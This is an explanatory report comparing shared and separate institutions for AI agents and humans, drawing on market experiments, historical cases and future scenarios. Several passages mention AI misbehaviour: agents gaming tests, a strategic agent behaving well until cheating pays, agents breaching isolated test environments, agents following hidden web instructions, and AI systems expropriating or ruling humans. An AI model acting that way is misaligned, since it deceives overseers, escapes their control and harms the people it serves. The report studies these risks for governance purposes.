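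Human review would be the hardest barrier to keep as trade grew. If each review took ten minutes, checking a million payments a day would require more than 20,000 people working eight-hour days. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that AI overseers monitor all activity, automated judges freeze suspicious payments, and humans review only the most difficult cases. If machines cleared 999 of every 1,000 payments, about 21 reviewers could handle the rest. But safety would then depend mostly on the AI overseers, which might make the same mistakes as the agents they monitor.

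### The flash crash

Separation is most directly designed to contain a fast financial collapse. According to Hadfield and Koh, about $1 trillion of value disappeared in 15 minutes in the 2010 flash crash. Automated programs were trading in fractions of a second. In such a spiral, one program sells because the price has fallen, its sale pushes the price lower, and the lower price triggers another program to sell. All this can happen before a human notices the first fall. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spill over into the human economy.

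Copies of one model could make price swings worse. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 percent chance of misreading a news report as a reason to sell. If their errors are independent, about ten sell and the price barely moves. If they are copies that always err together, there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 sell at once. Using different models might not solve this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that different models tend to fail in similar ways, and that a prompt that gets one model to break its rules often works on others.

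It is less clear how much the crash supports separation. Hadfield and Koh say that the programs probably made it worse, not that they caused it. The crash also happened in a market that humans and programs shared, and stock exchanges now pause trading after steep falls without moving the programs to a separate market.

The DeepMind researchers want similar brakes for agents, starting with higher charges for the fastest traders and ending, if necessary, with a pause on all but essential activity. They also suggest a tiny tax on each interaction. At a hundredth of a cent, an agent that made 100 offers would pay one cent, and one that made 10 million would pay $1,000. Both measures could work in a shared market, so the strongest reason to add a boundary is that they might fail.

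### When one side has the better agent

Tomašev and colleagues also expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which personal agents bargain for their owners far more often than humans could. An agent might renegotiate its owner's phone contract, insurance and electricity every night. Small differences in the agents' bargaining skill would then add up.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured such differences in *The Automated but Risky Game*, in which nine models bargained over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with deals between two strong agents, weak seller agents earned 9.5 percent less on average against strong buyer agents, and weak buyer agents paid roughly 2 percent more. Some buyer agents told the seller their owner's budget, and the seller then raised its price above the normal retail level. The models are now old, and no goods were actually sold.

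Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) is an example of an open economy by design. Agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, without asking them to approve individual deals. The average price was about $20. For the same item, Anthropic's strongest model at the time got $2.68 more as a seller than its smallest model, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. One broken bicycle sold between the same two people for $65 with the stronger model and $38 with the weaker one.

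Participants rated deals made by the two models as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. This was a small trial with volunteers from one company, but it suggests that people with worse agents may not realize they are at a disadvantage.

More capable models do not always get better deals, however. In a supply-chain test in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the more capable GPT-5.2 made fairer deals as a buyer, leaving more of the gain to the seller. The test included only OpenAI models, but it suggests that a model's training can matter as much as its ability. A company could presumably train its agent to bargain harder.

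A boundary around the agents' market would do little to solve these problems. If a person's agent overpaid by 12 percent inside the market, that person would have less money outside it. Equal credits would correct for unequal wealth but not for unequal skill. Zero-knowledge proofs would help more directly with the budget problem. These cryptographic methods let an agent prove that it can afford a price without revealing how much money it has.

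### Where the barriers weaken

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a fully closed agent economy would be useless to humans. An agent economy is valuable because it can affect the outside world, but agents can cause harm through the same channels. If agents can send software to customers, for example, they can also send a virus. Tomašev and colleagues call this conflict the leakage problem in their later paper. The barriers around an agent economy may also fail. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had breached test environments thought to be isolated.

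Barriers also become harder to use as more activity moves inside them. In a country that produces $1 trillion a year, if 1% of that passed through agent markets, a week-long halt would interrupt about $190 million of trade, and most people would hardly notice. If half did, the halt would interrupt nearly $10 billion, including wages and food deliveries. A regulator might then hesitate to halt trading even in the kind of crisis the barriers were built for.

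Some effects would cross even a well-guarded boundary. If a law firm replaces its clerks with agents, checks on the agents' payments won't protect the clerks' jobs. Tomašev and colleagues think this loss of work, and the inequality it could bring, may be the greatest challenge of an open agent economy. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes "human-only" service zones and taxes on agents' profits to fund basic services for everyone. Unlike currency controls, these measures would protect incomes directly, though courts would have to decide what counts as human work.

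A thriving agent economy could also make AI systems more powerful as a group. Tomašev and colleagues argue that general intelligence, meaning the ability to do any task humans routinely do, might first appear in a network of specialised agents that buy each other's skills. In the Harvard experiment, a group outperformed a single agent, which gives this idea modest support. The DeepMind researchers would therefore divide the market into compartments with monitored gateways between them, and quarantine agents that gathered resources too quickly. Dividing the market would make the economy safer, but it would also lose some of the cooperation that made it productive.

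### Would separation turn AI systems against humans?

Hanson and Grace would put humans and AI systems under one law to keep the line between them blurred. A separate economy would make that line clear by having its own currency and register of members. This separation matters for the argument that AI systems would respect human property because their own property depends on the same rules. An AI system that held only the separate economy's credits would have much less to lose by attacking human property than one with savings in dollars and shares in human companies.

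Controls on the exchange could also give AI systems a common grievance. Suppose a fault in one company's agents caused regulators to halt payments for a month. A million other agents, with nothing in common except being AI systems, would be unable to pay their bills. Humans could even take the agents' wealth without seizing any accounts, by never reopening the exchange.

Separation would also reduce the trade that Salib and Goldstein rely on to keep the peace. If the barriers cut each side's gain per sale in their model from 3 to 2, it would take 2,501 sales instead of 1,667 for peace to be worth more than a successful attack.

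Defenders of separation can answer that deliberate robbery is the wrong danger to worry about for now, because it requires AI systems capable of organising against humans. Present agents are more likely to do harm by mistake, because they invent facts and follow malicious instructions hidden in web pages. Such mistakes can happen with or without separate economies, and sharing every market would let them spread further. A disaster might also create the hostility that Hanson and Grace fear. If agents wiped out people's pensions, voters could demand that governments confiscate everything AI systems held.

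The boundary could depend on the activity instead of on whether a participant is a human or an AI system. Tomašev and colleagues expect rules to differ by sector, so agents might have to prove themselves in a closed market before running a power grid but not before ordering stationery. A regulator could also apply the barriers to anyone trading at machine speed, including a human using an ordinary trading program.

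As long as agents have human owners, humans have a stake on both sides of the boundary. If the exchange froze the robot company's credits, its shareholders and staff would have as much reason to protest as the landlord. This would change if AI systems owned the credits, as they could under Salib and Goldstein's proposal. Separation is therefore safer for agents that humans own than for AI systems with economic rights.

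Regulators could loosen the barriers gradually, agent by agent. An agent with a year of honest payments might have its daily limit raised from 5,000 credits to 50,000, and eventually trade in dollars like any business. But a strategic agent could behave well until its limit was high enough to make cheating worthwhile. A company could also replace the model behind an agent and keep the agent's credentials, so the new model would be trusted because of the old model's record.

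## What happened when unequal human groups lived under shared or separate law?

Humans and AI systems have never shared a legal system, but unequal groups of humans have. Other unequal groups have lived side by side under different laws. Assadi and Filan discuss several conquests and draw comparisons with AI. Other researchers, who were not writing about AI, have studied courts on American Indian reservations and in the Ottoman Empire.

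Assadi writes in *The case for AI property rights* that when a more advanced group gained by robbing a weaker one, the two often shared no legal system.

### Tasmania

Assadi considers Tasmania the most plausible case of a conqueror benefiting from taking everything. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population gradually lost many tools and skills. British colonists arrived in 1803 and took nearly all of the island. After years of scattered killing on both sides, the colonial government moved about 200 Aboriginal survivors to Flinders Island. By 1847 only 47 of the people held there were left.

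According to Assadi, the Aboriginal Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with and did not share a property system with the colonists. British law formally covered everyone, though. Around 1830 the governor, George Arthur, distributed painted boards that showed a settler hanging for killing an Aboriginal man, and an Aboriginal man hanging for killing a settler. The colony did hang Aboriginal men, but historians know of no settler tried there for killing an Aboriginal Tasmanian. Some negotiation also took place. In 1846 Aboriginal Tasmanians on Flinders Island petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with Arthur that he had not kept.

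Historians disagree about how many Tasmanians the colonists killed, how many died of disease, and whether to call the result genocide. In 2002, Keith Windschuttle accused other historians of exaggerating the killings, but most specialists rejected his account. A community descended from Aboriginal women and white seal hunters survives, although Assadi calls the Tasmanians "basically extinct".

### Cherokee removal

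The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi because they had treaties with the United States and had adopted American farming. Their legal order was separate, with its own courts and, from 1827, a written constitution, but it had agreed points of contact with the United States. The treaties that placed tribes on reservations guaranteed them their land forever, according to *Reservations and Federal Power*, a scholarly chapter.

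Georgia broke the Cherokee's separate legal arrangement by extending its laws over their land while barring them from testifying in court against white people. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but the state ignored the ruling and gave the land to white Georgians by lottery. In 1838 soldiers forced most of the Cherokee to move to what is now Oklahoma. The usual estimate is that about 4,000 died.

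Assadi argues that the removal was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises, which made later wars more costly. A Hoover Institution article cites a different explanation by the economists Anderson and McChesney. They argue that fighting for land became more attractive than buying it once the Civil War had left the United States with a standing army. On this account, the cost of war mattered more than the government's reputation.

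The lottery also fits poorly with Assadi's theory that robbing one group makes every owner feel unsafe. The winners held their plots under ordinary Georgia property law, and white landowners had little reason to fear being next, since everyone could see that race determined whose land was taken.

Assadi blames Andrew Jackson for abandoning Thomas Jefferson's better policy of teaching the tribes modern farming so that they would need less land. Historians dispute how different the two presidents were. Jefferson wrote in 1803 that he would be glad to see influential Indians run into debt, because they would then give up land to pay. Some historians think Jackson sincerely believed that removal would save the tribes from settlers. In the AXRP interview, Filan points out that even Jefferson's plan took much of the land, and Assadi agrees that it was economically rational, though he does not call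 it just. So humans could lose most of what they own to AI systems without the total expropriation that Assadi considers irrational.

### British India

Britain governed part of India directly and left about two-fifths of India's area to more than 500 princely states. The princes kept their own courts and taxes under British supervision. Assadi notes that the royal house of Hyderabad kept its lands until 1948, after the British had left.

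Between 1848 and 1856, however, Britain's governor-general annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and then the large state of Awadh for alleged misgovernment. A great rebellion followed in 1857. The next year Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' treaties, and the annexations largely stopped. This is the best support for Assadi in the three cases, because the annexations had alarmed other rulers and Britain changed course.

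But the princes were also useful, since they governed millions of people at little cost to Britain. Assadi says Spain made the Aztec royal family nobles for the same reason. He also describes an adviser who persuaded the Mongols to tax Chinese farmers instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. In all these cases the conquered were still useful to their conquerors. The cases are therefore better evidence for Salib and Goldstein's view that trade protects the weaker side than for Assadi's claim that humans would be safe after AI systems had stopped needing them.

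In *Direct versus Indirect Colonial Rule in India* (2010), the economist Lakshmi Iyer compared districts that Britain ruled directly with those it left under Indian rulers. Britain annexed some states because their rulers died without heirs, which Iyer treated as close to chance. Districts that Britain had ruled directly had fewer schools, health centres and roads long after independence. Ordinary people thus seem to have done better where separate rule survived, although they had not chosen either system.

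### Giving outside courts power over reservations

American Indian reservations allow a more careful comparison, because Congress changed the courts on some and not on others. In 1953, Public Law 280 gave six states authority over crimes and private lawsuits on most of their reservations and let other states opt in, without giving tribes a say. A bank with an unpaid loan could then sue an American Indian borrower in state court on some reservations but had to use the tribe's court on others.

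In *Sovereignty, Credible Commitments, and Economic Prosperity on American Indian Reservations*, Anderson and Parker (2008) compared income growth between 1969 and 1999 on 71 reservations. Income per person grew 35 percentage points more on the 22 reservations with state courts than on the others. The difference was still 31 points after they accounted for land, natural resources, education and the surrounding economy. They argue that outside lenders and investors hold back when a tribal government could change the rules after a deal, and that state courts solve this by making promises credible.

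The result would be misleading if Congress had picked reservations that were going to prosper anyway. *The Effects of Legal Institutions on Access to Credit* (Parker, 2010) traces most of the selection to a legal technicality. Eleven states had constitutions that disclaimed authority over Indian land, and lawyers advised Congress that it could not simply transfer power to them. Older income records also help address this concern. *Lessons in Fiscal Federalism*, a presentation by Anderson and Parker (2012), gives these average incomes per person, in 2012 dollars, for reservations with data in every year.

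| Year | 16 reservations that got state courts | 38 other reservations |
|---|---|---|
| 1915 | $2,988 | $3,257 |
| 1938 | $2,831 | $2,935 |
| 1969 | $8,198 | $6,405 |
| 1979 | $10,088 | $9,162 |
| 1989 | $9,325 | $8,229 |
| 1999 | $12,726 | $10,752 |

The two groups had similar incomes before the law, which supports the comparison. But the gap was about $1,800 in 1969 and about $2,000 in 1999. In this sample, nearly all of it therefore opened before the period covered by the 2008 study. That study used more reservations and adjusted for starting income, so the figures need not conflict, but the 31 points do not show that the benefit kept growing at the same rate for thirty years.

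In a 2012 draft, the economist Paul Glewwe found the idea plausible but doubted the evidence, because incomes on the other reservations had already been falling faster before the law. When the calculation allowed each reservation its own trend, the effect was statistically significant in only one of four versions. Using more years of data, Anderson and Parker found a significant effect in three of four versions in *Lessons in Fiscal Federalism from American Indian Nations* (2017). In their simplest estimate, state courts added $1,243 to income per person, compared with average growth of $8,393 since 1946.

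Lending data help show how courts could have had this effect. Parker found that private credit per person rose by at least 66 percent soon after state courts took over. American Indians' home loan applications were also 51 percent more likely to be approved where state courts had authority. Many tribes had little written commercial law and their judges rarely published decisions, so lenders could not predict what would happen if a borrower stopped paying. Parker does not assume that tribal judges were unfair. Human lenders would have the same difficulty predicting the decisions of a tribunal for AI agents if they could not follow its reasoning.

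State authority over reservations had drawbacks that income figures don't measure. Goldberg and Singleton, whom Anderson and Parker cite, interviewed about 350 residents and officials at 17 reservation sites. Residents under state authority usually rated the police and criminal justice worse than other residents did, and some tribal members were reluctant to report crimes to outside officers. Since 1968, a state has needed a tribe's consent to take on this authority, and no tribe has given it.

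That refusal is weaker evidence against shared courts than it looks, because some states offered only a package, so a tribe could not have state courts enforce loans while keeping its own police. A critic writing in ICT, a Native American news outlet, adds that most courts did not read the law as allowing lawsuits against the tribes themselves, which are the largest economic actors on most reservations. If so, the law could make an individual borrower's promises more credible but not a tribal government's.

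### Forcing independent groups under one government

Shared government had a different effect. In the nineteenth century the United States often put several independent bands of one tribe on the same reservation. Three Apache bands had to share the Mescalero Reservation, while the Jicarilla Apache got one of their own. *Forced Coexistence and Economic Development* (Dippel 2014) found that reservations that combined separate bands are 30 percent poorer today than those that did not, although the bands had a common language and culture. In a 2011 draft of the paper, which covers 182 reservations, average income per person in 2000 was $8,195 on the 80 that were forcibly combined and $12,198 on the others.

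Perhaps weaker bands were less able to resist being combined and would have been poorer anyway. Dippel partly addresses this by comparing reservations of the same tribe. He also uses mining rushes, because gold or silver on a band's old territory gave the government a stronger reason to clear the land and crowd bands together. These tribes did not mine, so the deposits did not reflect a band's abilities. Both methods gave similar results. A rush could have harmed people directly by bringing disease and hunger, so he checked the heights of 12,000 Native Americans measured in the 1890s and found only a very small effect.

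Dippel thinks the damage came through politics. Under a 1934 law, reservation councils made the laws, carried them out and controlled the courts, so a group that lost an election had no independent judge to protect it. Federal officials ran much of reservation government until the 1980s, when they handed over more of it. Two-thirds of the income gap in 2000 came from slower growth on the combined reservations during the 1990s, after this handover. Newspapers also reported more internal conflict on those reservations.

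Dippel's findings and Anderson and Parker's can both be true. State courts were established, had a long record of decisions, and were not controlled by any side on the reservation, whereas the councils were new and gave whoever won them power over everyone else. That is a reason to share courts before parliaments and to keep the judges independent of both sides, but it is not a general argument against self-government. Jorgensen and Taylor (2014), in *The Role of Cultural and Formal Institutions in American Indian Economic Development*, note that reservation economies grew about three times as fast as the American economy in the 1990s, though the public credits casinos with much of that growth.

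Previous dealings between the groups may also matter. In the sixteenth century Spanish officials forced native Peruvians, often from different ethnic groups, into new settlements. *Ethnic Diversity, Historical Economic Exchange, and Development* (Artiles 2026) found that today's inhabitants do better where the diverse groups had a history of exchanging crops. This would favour a long period of trade between humans and AI systems before any common government.

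### Choosing a court in the Ottoman Empire

Under Ottoman law, Christians and Jews could settle most private disputes with each other in their own religious courts or before an Islamic judge. Muslims could use only Islamic courts, which also heard any case between a Muslim and a non-Muslim subject. The economist Timur Kuran describes the results in *The Economic Ascent of the Middle East's Religious Minorities* (2004).

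For centuries, the choice of court made the legal systems more alike. Islamic law guaranteed a daughter a share of her father's estate, so a Christian or Jewish daughter who expected less from her own community's court could go to an Islamic judge. Christian and Jewish courts had to offer similar terms or lose cases. Merchants of every faith therefore faced similar limits, and their businesses stayed small and temporary because estates were split among many heirs and a partnership ended when any partner died.

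In the eighteenth century European law began to offer much more, including companies that outlived their founders. European merchants in the Ottoman Empire already had their own courts, run by their consuls. European embassies sold licences that gave Ottoman Christians and Jews tax exemptions and access to European law. *The Price of Legal Institutions* (Artunç, 2015) found that these licences were expensive and that some merchants bought several so they could switch courts when it suited them. By the early 1800s licence holders had driven other groups out of trade with Europe.

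Muslim merchants had no such choice and fell behind. In *The Financial Power of the Powerless* (2018), Kuran and Jared Rubin found that Muslims, men and members of the elite paid higher interest than others on loans in seventeenth- and eighteenth-century Istanbul. They argue that courts were reluctant to rule against these privileged borrowers, so lenders had less reason to trust their promises to repay. Human courts that always favoured humans could likewise make it more expensive for humans to borrow from AI systems.

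Other historians give more weight to the minorities' schooling, languages and family ties abroad, and think Islamic law was more flexible than Kuran allows. The Ottoman government eventually set up commercial courts on a French model, which Muslims could also use. The minorities' gains were not secure. In 1942 the Turkish Republic imposed a wealth tax, and officials charged non-Muslims several times as much as Muslims. Many non-Muslims lost their businesses. War and nationalism probably contributed more to this than the old courts did, but officials could still identify who was non-Muslim.

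### Where the comparison with AI fails

The groups in these cases were unequal mainly in weapons, wealth and organisation, and the weaker ones could narrow the gap. The Cherokee learned American law and farming methods within a few decades. Groups also intermarried, and John Ross, who led Cherokee resistance to removal, had mostly Scottish ancestors. Humans may never catch up with AI systems in the same way, and no family would belong to both groups. The Cherokee lost their land even with these advantages, so the failures should count for more than the successes in judging the risk to humans.

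Similar lifespans matter as well. An Ottoman merchant's fortune was divided when he died, but an AI system might keep its wealth and go on investing it for centuries. Shared inheritance law would then break up human fortunes in each generation while leaving the AI system's intact.

Humans may have one advantage that no conquered people had. Because humans train AI systems, they have some influence over the systems' goals, though they may not get the goals they intended.

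The stronger side also designed the rules in most of these cases. Britain decided which Indian rulers to keep, and Congress decided which tribes would answer to state courts. These cases are therefore weak evidence about separate institutions that both sides freely agree on. With AI, humans would write the first rules while they were stronger and might have to live under them after becoming weaker.

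The Ottoman sultans also granted European merchants their own courts when the empire was at the height of its power, and could at first treat this as a favour. By the nineteenth century the European states were stronger and would not give the courts up. The Ottoman government cancelled the privileges in 1914, after the First World War began, but the European powers accepted this only in a peace treaty of 1923.

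## What futures have been described under shared and separate institutions?

No human group has ever thought a thousand times faster than its neighbours or doubled its numbers by copying itself. Writers studying how institutions would work under such conditions therefore have to use scenarios, which are detailed descriptions of possible futures. The four below range from one in which humans and AI systems live apart under shared property law to one in which a single AI system rules everybody.

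### Retired humans beside fast minds

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes a world run by ems, short for brain emulations. Engineers scan a human brain and run a model of it on a fast computer, and the model thinks and behaves like that person. Employers copy the most productive ems many times, so wages fall close to the cost of the hardware and humans can no longer earn a living. Most ems live in a few hot, crowded cities. A typical em thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human, the economy may double every few weeks, and the era lasts a year or two.

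Humans live far from these cities, mostly comfortably retired on their investments in the em economy, according to a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on the economics website Econlib (2016). Hanson thinks ems may be reluctant to rob or kill humans if both groups depend on the same or closely connected legal, financial and political systems and ems keep social ties with humans.

Shared law could come to disadvantage humans without anyone changing a statute. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have known or done, and in the chapter *Rules* Hanson writes that this person is likely to be an em. In the ten minutes a human might take to read a contract, an em that thinks 1,000 times as fast has the equivalent of a week. A judge who expected the human to notice whatever a reasonable em would notice in those ten minutes would rule against her very often.

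Caplan argues that ems live too fast for humans to be safe. In a later Econlib post he supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5 percent chance of expropriating humans, and puts the resulting risk at about 40 percent per human year, which implies roughly 100 generations a year. A typical em lives through 1,000 years in a human year. If a generation lasts 25 years, that is 40 generations, and the risk is 18 percent. But Hanson's ems can work for up to a few centuries before they retire. If a generation lasts 250 years, four pass in a human year, and the risk is 2 percent.

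The calculation also assumes that the chance of ems breaking a rule doesn't depend on how long they have kept it, although a rule kept for a thousand years might be harder to break than a new one. Hanson didn't dispute the arithmetic. He replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and could say little about what would happen to humans after the em era ended.

### Zones under one property law

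In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Tegmark (2017) describes a future in which the Earth is divided into three kinds of zone. Machine zones contain factories, computers and superintelligent AI systems. In mixed zones, humans live among robots, cyborgs and uploads, which are human minds that run on computers. Human-only zones ban technologically enhanced people and machines with human-level general intelligence. Humans in this future put a boundary around themselves, rather than around AI agents as Tomašev and colleagues propose.

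In one scenario, the AI systems have agreed on a government whose only rule is to protect the private property of every intelligent being. Human-only zones exist because groups of humans early on forbade selling property there to non-humans. In the mixed zones, land is the only thing humans own that the machines want to buy. Most landowners have sold a little land in return for a guaranteed income for themselves and their descendants.

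The zones depend on a shared institution, property rights, even though humans make local rules and run their own economy in theirs. The humans could not stop the machines from taking the land, so they are safe only while the machines respect their ownership.

Tegmark doubts that this would last, because the AI systems might merge or the smartest might take over. The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects machines to respect humans for having created them, but Tegmark points out that humans owe their existence to their DNA and still use birth control, which keeps them from passing it on. AI systems could also get the land lawfully by persuading people to sell it, since even someone who hated the machines might sell a field to save a sick child.

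### One legal order with AI officials

Kolt describes, through analysis rather than a story, a legal system in which humans and AI systems are subject to the same law. In this system, AI systems gradually go from obeying and using the law to drafting, interpreting and enforcing it.

Using AI to enforce laws may change daily life the most. Police and tax officials now catch only some offenders because they have limited time. AI agents could watch every traffic camera and fine every driver who went slightly over the limit, and officials might eventually let the agents choose which laws to enforce and against whom. Kolt fears that such "perfect enforcement" would end civil disobedience. People who wanted to challenge a law could also be punished before their case reached a court.

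He describes several ways in which humans could become unable to understand or obey law that still formally applied to them. AI systems might change the rules faster than people could learn them, give reasons that no human could follow, or require precautions that only a machine could take. This is the legal side of the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which can happen without anyone breaking a law.

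One remedy is to build AI systems that treat the law as binding in itself. Kolt takes this idea from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a healthy legal system use rules to judge their own conduct, not just to avoid penalties. Such an AI system would respect the purpose of a tax law instead of looking for loopholes. Kolt considers this hard to achieve, because developers would have to tell real commitment from good behaviour during tests, and AI agents already tend to game tests.

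Kolt doesn't settle who would have final authority if humans and AI systems shaped the law together. Simon Chesterman, in *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), thinks that question may matter more than whether AI systems become legal persons. If AI systems could reason and act far beyond human comprehension, he writes, the human legal order might not remain sovereign.

### One ruler

In another of Tegmark's scenarios, the "benevolent dictator", a single superintelligent AI system runs the world. Its makers gave it the goal of human flourishing, and it keeps everyone in luxury. It has divided the Earth into sectors for people with different interests, such as art, religion or traditional farming. Each sector has its own rules, and people can usually move between sectors. Everywhere, the AI system forbids people to harm others, make weapons or build a rival superintelligence. Everyone wears a bracelet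 that can monitor, sedate or execute them.

If one AI system makes and enforces the law for everybody, there is no longer a choice between shared and separate institutions. Humans could do something similar. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises Tegmark's "1984" scenario, in which a human-led surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research and permanently stops progress towards superintelligence.

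| | Ems and retired humans | Zones | One legal order | AI dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who makes the law?** | Em cities, perhaps by betting on which policies will work | AI systems agree on property law, and human zones add local rules | Humans and AI systems together, with a growing AI share | The AI system |
| **Who enforces it?** | Em police, including short-lived copies that search private data | The AI systems | Humans at first, then increasingly AI agents | The AI system, through bracelets |
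| **What do humans live on?** | Investments in the em economy | Their own economy, or income from land sales | Kolt does not say | Whatever the AI system provides |
| **Where do AI systems live?** | A few dense cities | Machine zones and mixed zones | Anywhere, since the law draws no map | Anywhere it chooses |
| **What probably breaks first?** | Respect for human property, as em generations pass | The ban on land sales, or peace among the AI systems | Humans' ability to understand and challenge the law | Humans' freedom to choose another goal |

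### A dispute over land

Suppose AI-run firms own nine tenths of all wealth, and one of them wants to build a power plant on the site of a small town. The town has 1,000 homes, each worth $500,000. Residents own 600 and rent the other 400. The cleared site would be worth $2 billion to the firm.

Hanson proposes that em cities might distribute land by combinatorial auction, in which people can bid for a bundle of things at once. If the town were part of such a city, the firm could bid for all 1,000 plots together, and residents who could raise only $500 million would have to leave. But in Hanson's scenario humans mostly live outside em cities, and if ordinary ownership applied to the town, each of the 600 owners could refuse to sell.

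The difference in speed would make their refusal a problem for ems. An owner who asked for a week to think would keep an em negotiator waiting for what felt like 19 years, and a two-year lawsuit could outlast the entire em era. Ems would therefore have a strong reason to want quicker procedures, which would suit humans badly.

Caplan doubts that the economy could double every month and writes on Econlib that something as simple as zoning could prevent it. Hanson answers that people eventually overcame the obstacles to earlier leaps, such as the move from farming to industry. In this town the residents are the obstacle, so the forecast of extremely fast growth rests on the political assumption that people who live on useful land will either sell it or lose the power to refuse.

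Hanson also says in the same exchange that humans could own most of the em economy for a while, so a homeowner might hold shares in the firm trying to buy her house. A tenant with no investments would gain nothing if her landlord sold, and she would have to move.

Tenants in Tegmark's mixed zones have the same problem, because property law protects people who own something and the guaranteed income goes to those who had land to sell. Tegmark accepts that some people might live in squalor, because the only rule is respect for property.

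In a human-only zone the firm couldn't buy the houses, but it could campaign to lift the ban. It might offer $2 million for every owner-occupied house if the residents changed the rule. If the owners decided by majority vote, 301 who wanted the money would outvote 299 who wanted to stay. The 299 would then live beside a power plant, and many would probably sell too. If changing the rule needed every owner's consent, one owner could block the change. So the zone's survival depends on how residents can amend the ban. The scenario leaves that open, along with whether the ban covers a 99-year lease, or a human who builds the plant herself and sells the electricity to the machines.

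A commenter on Hanson's post *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it corrodes metal and feeds fires. They would subsidise the people already alive, but newcomers who needed oxygen would have to buy it. Tegmark's property rule wouldn't clearly protect humans from this, since nobody owns the atmosphere.

Under Kolt's single legal order, the firm could ask the government to use compulsory purchase. Many governments can force owners to sell land for public projects such as power plants, usually at market value. An AI system in the ministry might draft the order, another might help the judge review it, and a third might carry out the evictions. The owners would get $300 million in total for their houses, and most of the gain from the $2 billion site would go to others. Residents who sat in the road would be fined immediately.

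Every AI system in this chain could obey the law in letter and spirit, but that would help the residents only if the law already protected them. Kolt recognises that agents complying with existing laws could still cause serious harm, because lawmakers wrote those laws for humans. He also warns that different agents are likely to run on a handful of underlying models. The ministry's system and the judge's might therefore make the same mistake, and the review would not catch it.

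The AI dictator would make the decision alone. Its goal is human flourishing and it keeps a sector for traditional life, so it might build the plant in a desert. It might also conclude that the residents would be happier in a new town and move them. Nobody could appeal, and the residents could not predict the decision from the rules, because it would depend on how the AI system interpreted its goal. Private firms would hold nine tenths of wealth only if the dictator let them.

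In the "1984" state, the ban on advanced AI might prevent the firms from becoming so rich. Human officials would still decide who kept their land, and a state with that much surveillance would have little to fear from the town's protests.

### What scenarios can show

Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, applies standard theories from economics, physics and other fields, and works out the details until they fit together. Where he has to pick a value, he chooses the most likely one or one simple enough to allow further analysis. The added detail makes the picture vivid but makes the whole scenario less likely to come true. If a scenario rests on ten independent assumptions, each 80 percent likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11 percent.

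Detailed scenarios let a reader change one assumption and see what else changes. Caplan's estimate of the risk to humans falls from 40 percent a year to 2 percent if a generation of ems is long. One voting rule determines whether the human-only town survives. These results show which details deserve more work, but not how likely these futures are.

Some assumptions in these futures now look wrong. Hanson expected that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human abilities when emulated human brains ("ems") arrived. Companies now sell AI agents that do the work of skilled software engineers, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Tegmark came closer in 2017, when he reported that most AI researchers expected machines built from scratch to come first, just as engineers built aeroplanes before mechanical birds.

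AI systems of any kind would be fast and cheap to copy, and would push down wages, but they might not have human-like minds. Writers disagree about whether human-like minds would be good for humans. Hanson hopes that ties between ems and humans will protect humans. Caplan, in another Econlib (2016) post, expects human-like AI systems to do terrible things to the first humans they meet, and robot-like ones to leave humans in charge. But he seems to assume that a robot-like system has no goals besides its owner's. Salib and Goldstein's argument starts from systems whose goals differ from their owners', so today's AI systems may have neither the sympathy that Hanson hopes for nor the obedience that Caplan expects.

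These futures also need a way to tell humans from AI systems, which could be difficult. Suppose Ana lives in the town's human-only zone, and her AI delegate handles her money and signs contracts for her. If the delegate agrees to sell her house to a firm with human shareholders and AI managers, it isn't obvious whether the buyer counts as human.

Ems would make this even harder. A copy of Ana's mind would remember growing up in the house and might expect to inherit it. If the zone counted copies as human, the firm could hire thousands of them to buy the town, but if it counted them as machines, Ana could lose the right to her home by moving her mind to a computer.

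## Why do institutions and standards become hard to change?

The human-only town survives only while its ban on selling land stays hard to change. Many rules last without that protection because each person who follows a rule gives others a reason to follow it. Economists first studied this effect in machines and technical standards, and political scientists then applied the idea to laws and governments.

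### Two technologies and a hundred choosers

A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. W. Brian Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how this can leave everyone with the worse of two options. In his example, people arrive one at a time and permanently choose technology A or B. Each person's payoff depends on how many others have already made the same choice.

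| Earlier adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payoff from A** | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
| **Payoff from B** | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 | 34 |

The first person would get 10 from A and 4 from B, so she chooses A. Each choice of A slightly raises its payoff for the next person, while B's stays at 4. After ten people have chosen A, the eleventh would get 11 from A and 4 from B. Nobody has a reason to choose B, although its payoff would exceed A's once more than thirty people had chosen it. If payoffs rise evenly between the columns, a hundred people who all choose A get 1,495 in total, compared with 1,885 if they had all chosen B.

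Economists call this lock-in, and they usually mean that people are stuck with something worse. The word has a broader meaning in writing about the far future.

The mistake also becomes more expensive to correct. At the start, a government could establish B by paying the first twenty people to choose it, for a total of about 63. If it waited until a hundred people had chosen A, it would have to pay 54 newcomers a total of about 435, and the first hundred would still be using A. A subsidy of 5 per person would not be enough then, because the next person gets 20 from A and 4 from B. Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the argument, warns that small subsidies for a technology that has fallen behind won't revive it, while large ones may drive out its rival.

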